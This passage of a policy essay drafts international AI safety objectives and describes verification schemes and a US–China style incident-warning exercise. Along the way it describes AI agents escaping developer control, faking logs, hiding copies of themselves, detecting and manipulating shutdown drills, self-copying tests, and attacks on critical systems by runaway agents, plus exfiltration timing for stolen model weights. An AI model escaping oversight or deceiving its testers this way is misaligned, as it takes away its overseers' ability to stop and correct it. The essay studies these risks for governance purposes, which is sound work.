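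These two cases are famous because things went badly. An exercise that prevented confusion by leading a ministry to correct a telephone list would attract no attention, so the overall record is hard to judge. RAND could make its own influence easier to trace by publishing, a year after each report, which of the plans players asked for now exist. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to Beijing in 2025, and the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel in September 2026. But Bessent made his proposal two months after the disclosure of an actual attack on a company by AI agents, which is a more likely cause than the exercise.

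## A set of AI objectives and an exercise built from these cases

An exercise is more likely to change policy if it tests something a government has already promised to do. The earlier cases provide elements of both the promise and the test.

| Case | Outcome sought | Indicator | Who checks | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | No civilian material goes into weapons | Kilograms and days | IAEA inspectors | They tracked declared material but missed Iraq's secret plants |
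| Paris Agreement | Warming stays well below 2°C | Temperature and tonnes | Scientists, but nobody grades each state | Projected warming fell, though not far enough |
| 1986 notification convention | Other countries can protect themselves | No number | The state that had the accident, and foreign radiation monitors | Regular joint drills, and one suspicious release that no state reported |
| US–China AI channel | No misunderstanding between the two | Nothing agreed | Nobody | No public sign yet that it works |
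| September 2026 leaders' call | AI stays under human control | Thresholds without values | An institution that does not exist | A follow-up meeting of 31 countries |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Nobody builds superintelligence before it is safe | Training compute and chips | US and Chinese inspectors | No state has adopted it |
| Common climate scenarios | Studies that people can compare | Emissions and warming | Researchers, with governments approving summaries | A worst case that many readers took for a forecast |
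| Canada's workshop | Policies that hold up in several futures | None | Nobody | Recommendations without thresholds |
| RAND's exercises | Plans that exist before a crisis | Players' judgements | RAND's own staff | Lists of missing plans, with little trace of government action |

Nuclear safeguards are the only arrangement in force with both a numerical objective and outside inspection. The 1986 convention has neither, but its members regularly rehearse the duty they accepted. An AI agreement could combine a numerical objective, outside inspection and regular exercises.

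### Six draft objectives

The following objectives are illustrative. No government has proposed them as a set, and the thresholds are invented to show what real ones might look like.

| Draft objective | Best available indicator | Possible threshold | Who could verify it | Who has accepted something like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI system gives anyone significant help towards a chemical or biological weapon able to cause mass casualties | How many untrained people complete a harmless stand-in task with and without the model | If 10 percentage points more succeed with it, the developer withholds it until its safeguards pass a test | AI institutes from two countries, using the same method | Nearly all states ban such weapons, but without mentioning AI |
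| 2. People can direct, correct and stop every AI system | None usable; shutdown drills cover a small part | A developer that can't stop all its agents within an hour takes them offline | A national regulator, arriving unannounced | 22 leaders, as a principle |
| 3. Nobody steals a model that has crossed a danger threshold | Results of mock thefts | If the attackers copy a tenth of a dummy model, the developer moves the real one to a safer site | A national cyber agency, with foreign reviewers | The EU, whose AI Act requires adequate protection |
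| 4. A person makes every decision to use nuclear weapons | None usable | None, because this is a red line | Nobody outside the state concerned | The United States, China and dozens of others |
| 5. States promptly warn each other of serious AI incidents | Time from the developer's discovery to the warning | One day, or one hour if the incident is continuing | The state that receives the warning | Parties to the 1986 convention, for nuclear accidents; the United States and China, in outline, for AI |
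| 6. No AI agent attacks another state's critical systems | Number of confirmed attacks | After one, the developer takes similar agents offline until it has explained the cause | The victim's investigators | All UN members, in a voluntary norm that predates such agents |

### Help with weapons

The first objective covers "anyone", not just small groups, so that it also applies to states. It leaves out nuclear weapons because the countries that have them would be unlikely to agree to keep AI out of their weapons laboratories. The objective would still not cover a virus that scientists designed for vaccine research.

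States have already accepted much of the substance of these objectives. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop biological weapons or help anyone else to do so, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Neither defines how much help from an AI model is too much.

Companies have tried to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) both describe a level of help that calls for stronger safeguards. So does OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose wording *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes. The company began rewriting that document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The thresholds sound alike, but they differ in who gets the help and what the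 company compares it with:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
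| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, known weapons | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |

Whether the gain reaches 10 points depends on the baseline. Suppose each year's best model lets another 3 per cent of novices complete the stand-in task. The gain is only 3 points over the previous year's model, but it passes 10 points in the fourth year when measured against people with no AI model. A treaty should therefore fix the baseline, as OpenAI did.

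Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. It reasons that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Even if that is true of each release, this reasoning lets the least careful developer set the standard. Anthropic has faced the same problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now only recommends to the whole industry some protections it used to promise on its own. Anthropic argues that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

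States could not simply copy a company's text into a treaty. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May, according to its version history. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve companies' policies and found that only eight set conditions for halting development plans. The companies also judge themselves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the latest changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability.

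Government institutes could do the judging, but a proper trial is slow. If 5 per cent of people succeed using only the internet and 15 per cent succeed with the model, testers need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting them and supervising the laboratory work could take months, and the developer may have a newer model by then.

A written test is quicker. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that novices using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory as novices with only the internet. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so a high score doesn't prove that the novices could make the virus. States could impose safeguards based on the written test and use the longer trial to decide whether to lift them.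 They would also save time by accepting each other's results. CFG similarly proposed that a model declared low-risk by one country with adequate AI laws could enter another's market without new procedures.

### Losing control, and attacks that nobody ordered

The second objective has no usable indicator. Testers can measure abilities that would help an AI system escape, and the UK institute reported that the best success rates in its self-copying tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. But these tests measure what a model can do when asked, and a system could have the ability without ever using it.

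The companies' thresholds don't fill the gap. Google DeepMind's first warning level for this danger applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. This threshold is cautious, but it doesn't give another government anything to measure.

Anthropic has a threshold for a related danger, AI that speeds up its own development. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI, if automated research is a plausible cause. METR's estimate of 1.9 times was close to that, and its range of uncertainty extended past 2. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's baseline also includes its fastest earlier stretch of at least three model generations. But negotiators who wrote "twice as fast" into a treaty would face the same difficulty, because an estimate of 1.9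 would be within the limit and the other side could reasonably argue that the true figure was above it.

A regulator can at least test whether a company knows which agents it is running. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, ask for a list of every active agent and time how long the company takes to stop them all. The results would have been useful before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. But the drill works only on agents that let people stop them. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so a company could pass the drill while running an agent that had hidden copies of itself elsewhere.

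At least something can be counted for the sixth objective. The best-defined capability threshold for cyberattacks is no longer much use as a limit, because OpenAI's models have crossed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model met this definition, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did.

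Crossing the threshold led to safeguards, not a ban. In November the company gave another model at that level, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. The same ability lets engineers repair flaws before attackers exploit them, which is a good reason not to ban it.

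However, OpenAI's caution in August is worth copying. The company tightened its controls when it could not rule out the danger, much as the IAEA's board can act without proof of diversion.

States could instead regulate who uses such models. In The Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, suggests identity checks and monitoring. He acknowledges that this conflicts with open models, whose use nobody can monitor or revoke. He also reports that Chinese officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced models, so Beijing may be more open to the idea than its companies' past releases suggest.

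The hardest word in the sixth objective is "attacks", which as drafted covers attacks that governments order as well as those by runaway agents. UN members endorsed a voluntary norm in 2015 against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure, but Biden was still complaining of Chinese cyberattacks on such targets at his last meeting with Xi in 2024. A version limited to runaway agents would be easier to sign, but governments could pass off their own operations as accidents. The broad wording is therefore better, even though some signatories will probably break it.

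### Who decides to use a nuclear weapon

The fourth objective has the firmest diplomatic basis. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made the nuclear statement. Two months earlier, 60 countries including the United States, Britain and France had endorsed the same principle at a conference on military AI in Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). Russia did not join either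 statement.

The Lima text covers the decision but not the information behind it. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that American policy at the time went further and kept a person involved in "informing and executing" such decisions. In a crisis, an AI system could wrongly report incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond could order a launch because an adviser had no time to check the report. This would still meet the Lima objective, since a human made the decision.

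The Future of Life Institute and its partner, the Strategic Foresight Group, propose that engineers physically separate the launch command from the systems that detect threats and advise leaders, and that anyone using AI to detect a threat check the result against another source of information. Both measures are sensible, but other countries could not verify that a state had adopted them. Foreign inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see software, and the details of nuclear command are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The two organizations suggest national audits, which would reassure a government about its own systems but do little to reassure its rivals.

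Parties can still respect an unverified red line if none of them wants to cross it, and few leaders would want a machine to decide for them whether to use nuclear weapons. A state that expects a first strike to kill its leaders is the exception. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this case, although it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. A complete text would have to cover such systems, which the Lima statement does not mention.

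Negotiators would do better to start from the 2024 text than from the unwritten understanding on military AI that Bessent reported after Trump and Xi met in November 2026. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, and the quoted passage does not mention the armed forces.

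### The attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defeat

An objective against theft has to specify how strong a thief the company must be able to stop. Nuclear regulators have long had to answer the same question about saboteurs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has included a "design basis threat" in its rules since 1979. It describes the attackers that the NRC says a nuclear site must be able to defend against "with high assurance". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, it sets the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an insider. Their number and the details of their weapons are secret.

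The NRC then sends a team to play those attackers. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes a two-visit inspection of every plant once every three years. On the first visit, specialists use a model of the site to work through attack scenarios and look for weak points in the defence. On the second, a mock force uses what they learned to stage several commando-style raids with simulated weapons, trying to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. The plant has to staff two guard forces, one for the exercise and one to guard against real intruders.

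The raids are not pass-or-fail tests, according to an archived NRC fact sheet, but inspectors review any serious weakness and the owner has to deal with it. The NRC also reassesses the threat periodically, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The objective, the official scenario and the exercise therefore depend on each other. If intelligence agencies report that terrorists have acquired a new weapon, the NRC can revise the scenario, and the next raid will test whether the guards can cope with the change. RAND's exercise had no regulator who could order anyone to write the missing plans.

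The arrangement has had problems. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, even though the firm also guarded many of the plants. The U.S. Code's *Security evaluations* now requires the NRC to limit such conflicts of interest and to make the raids simulate the official threat as closely as practicable. The raids are the most realistic test of a plant's defences, but they stopped from September 2001 to February 2003, when people most feared an attack, because guards and inspectors were too busy with the real alert.

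Critics of design basis threats also suspect that regulators choose an attacker whom owners can afford to stop. Putting the threat in writing at least lets others challenge that choice, as Congress did in 2005 when it listed the factors that the NRC had to consider, including coordinated teams and help from several employees.

### A design basis threat for model weights

RAND has already described the attackers. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts them into five classes, of which the upper three matter most here:

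| Class | Typical attacker | Rough limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND numbers its security levels to match its classes of attacker, so level 4 is meant to stop class 4 attackers. Anthropic recommends roughly that level for any model that could replace the rare experts who develop novel weapons. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 only for models that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams. For models that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it recommends "level 2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It reasons that the people who would gain most from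 such a model are unlikely to be capable thieves. But they may not need to steal it themselves, because a state could steal the model for its own reasons and then lose control of the copy.

American plant owners don't have to defend against a foreign government, because the rules leave that to the armed forces. The same exemption would make an AI rule nearly useless, since foreign intelligence services are among those most likely to steal a frontier model. Companies would need help from their own governments, such as warnings from intelligence agencies and background checks on staff. Anthropic also suggests reducing the burden through a credible safety regime, in which member developers would not have to treat each other as threats. This assumes that members would stop spying on each other, which arms control treaties have rarely achieved.

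Suppose states chose class 4 plus one insider as the official threat. A national cyber agency would play the thieves, and the company would place a dummy file, as large as the real model, behind the same defences. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. Over an ordinary connection that carries 125 megabytes a second, the thieves would need

10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (1.25 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 8,000 seconds,

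or a little over two hours. If the company let only 1 megabyte a second leave those servers, the theft would take more than 11 days, and the guards would have about 28 hours to notice before a tenth of the file was gone.

This would give negotiators a deadline comparable to the IAEA's detection times. The threshold leaves a margin because a tenth of a model is of little use to a thief. Insiders are harder to deal with because they may be able to carry the model out on a disk without using the network.

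A few successful defences would be only weak evidence of security. If a company repelled all five of five independent mock thefts, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. By contrast, the company could learn exactly what to repair from a single successful theft.

Other states have an interest in the result, but no company will let a foreign agency attack its servers. Those states could instead learn the class of attacker, the date and whether the company fixed the weaknesses, without learning what the weaknesses were. For more assurance, they could copy the IAEA's advisory missions, in which a country invites foreign experts to review how it protects its nuclear sites.

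### A joint exercise on incident warning

The fifth objective is the best place to start a joint exercise, because Washington and Beijing have already agreed on its outline. Reddy considers warnings and crisis communication the most feasible area of cooperation between them. He notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, also supports sharing risk information across borders. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

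Company policies would not be enough to ensure that governments are warned. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to overall public safety. But an agent could break into a foreign ministry without reaching any such level, and the policy would then not apply.

Singapore would be a plausible sponsor. It has joined the leaders' call and works closely with both the United States and China, and if it paid for the exercise, neither of them would control the scenario. One American and one Chinese specialist could write the scenario under a Singaporean chair. Officials from each country would form a team, but the teams would play invented states, A and B, so that neither government had to reveal what it fears from the other.

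Each state team would have five players, one each for the leader's office, the foreign ministry, the armed forces, the cyber agency and the AI regulator. Staff from AI companies would play a developer in A, and officials from a smaller country would play a third state, C. The teams would sit in separate rooms and could communicate only through the contact points, with interpreters. A control group would play everyone else and decide the consequences of each choice.

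In the morning, A and B would separately judge ten short written incidents. In the afternoon they would face a live one:

| Time | What happens | Who has to decide what |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The computers at B's largest port fail, and technicians find hundreds of intruders | B: whether to ask other states for an explanation |
| 13:10 | The developer in A notices that 40 of its agents are missing from a test | The developer: whether to tell its government |
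| 13:45 | B traces the intruders to rented servers in A | B: whether to put its armed forces on alert |
| 14:15 | The developer finds that some of its logs are false | A: whether to warn B before it knows the cause |
| 15:00 | The intruders reach B's power grid | B: whether to attack the servers |
| 15:30 | C finds the same intruders in a hospital | A: whom else to warn |
| 16:15 | The developer stops the agents | B: what evidence would satisfy it |

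The control group would change later events to fit earlier decisions. If A called at 13:30 and cut off the servers, the intruders would never reach the power grid. RAND's players could not affect the crisis this way.

Observers would record how long the developer took to tell its government and how long the government took to tell B. They would also check whether the first message covered what had happened, where, and whether it was continuing.

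A warning can arrive on time and still fail if nobody believes it. At every event, each player in B would therefore write down how likely it was that A's government had ordered the attack. Suppose a player starts at 50 per cent. She thinks an innocent government would send a warning nine times out of ten, and a guilty one six times out of ten, to cover its tracks. After the warning, she should put the chance of guilt at

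(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4.

The message has barely helped. If A also lets B's officials watch it shut down the servers, which she thinks a guilty government would allow only one time in ten, the chance falls to 10 per cent. A large gap between the two results would be a reason for the organisers to write such an offer into the procedure for the channel.

The after-action report should come out within two months. It would include the scenario, the times, the scores and the wording the organisers propose to change, but no names or details of real defences. A year later, the sponsor could publish a second note on which changes the two governments had made. Publishing the scenario means nobody can use it again, but that is a small loss if other countries learn from it.

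### Scoring the ten judgements

For each of the morning's ten incidents, the teams answer one question under the draft rule: if the agent had come from our country, would we warn the other side? Suppose they answer like this:

| | B would warn | B would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would warn | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A would not | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The teams agree on seven incidents out of ten, but some of that agreement would occur even if they ignored the incidents and answered at random. A says yes half the time and B says yes 60 per cent of the time, so by chance they would both say yes in 30 per cent of cases and both say no in 20 per cent. The expected agreement is

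0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the teams achieved:

(0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.4 is on the border between "fair" and "moderate", which is poor for a rule meant to prevent a war. With only ten incidents, the 95 per cent interval runs roughly from −0.2 to 1, so the organisers could not be sure that the teams had done better than chance. At the same rates, they would need a little over 20 incidents to show that.

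The organisers should spend most of their time on the three incidents that divided the teams, using the reasons each team wrote for its answers. Suppose B would have warned about a stolen model, while A thought a theft was not an "AI incident". B would also have warned about an intrusion in which AI involvement was only suspected, while A wanted proof first. Both disagreements come from faults in the wording, so the drafters can add theft to the definition and replace "caused by an AI agent" with "possibly caused by an AI agent". In the third case, only A would have reported an agent that entered an empty test server. B may have thought this too trivial to mention, and the drafters could move it to a monthly summary.

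If the first two changes led A to agree and the third case stayed in dispute, agreement would rise to 90 per cent and kappa to about 0.78. But the same players would already have spent an afternoon discussing these incidents, so their second score would be weak evidence that the new wording works. The organisers should test it with new teams on at least 20 fresh incidents, some serious and some trivial. If nearly every incident obviously called for a warning, kappa could be low despite high agreement. For example, if both teams would warn in eight out of ten incidents and each team alone would warn in one of the other two, agreement would be 80 per cent but kappa would be slightly below zero.

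The teams can also agree and both be wrong, so independent judges should review the three incidents in which neither team would warn, in case one was an early sign of something worse. In the next round, each team should also say, for every incident, whether it would expect a warning if the agent had come from the other country. The most dangerous cases are those in which the victim expects a warning and the responsible state sees no reason to give one. Kappa gives these cases the same weight as a needless warning about a test server, so the organisers should count them separately and rewrite the rule until none remain.
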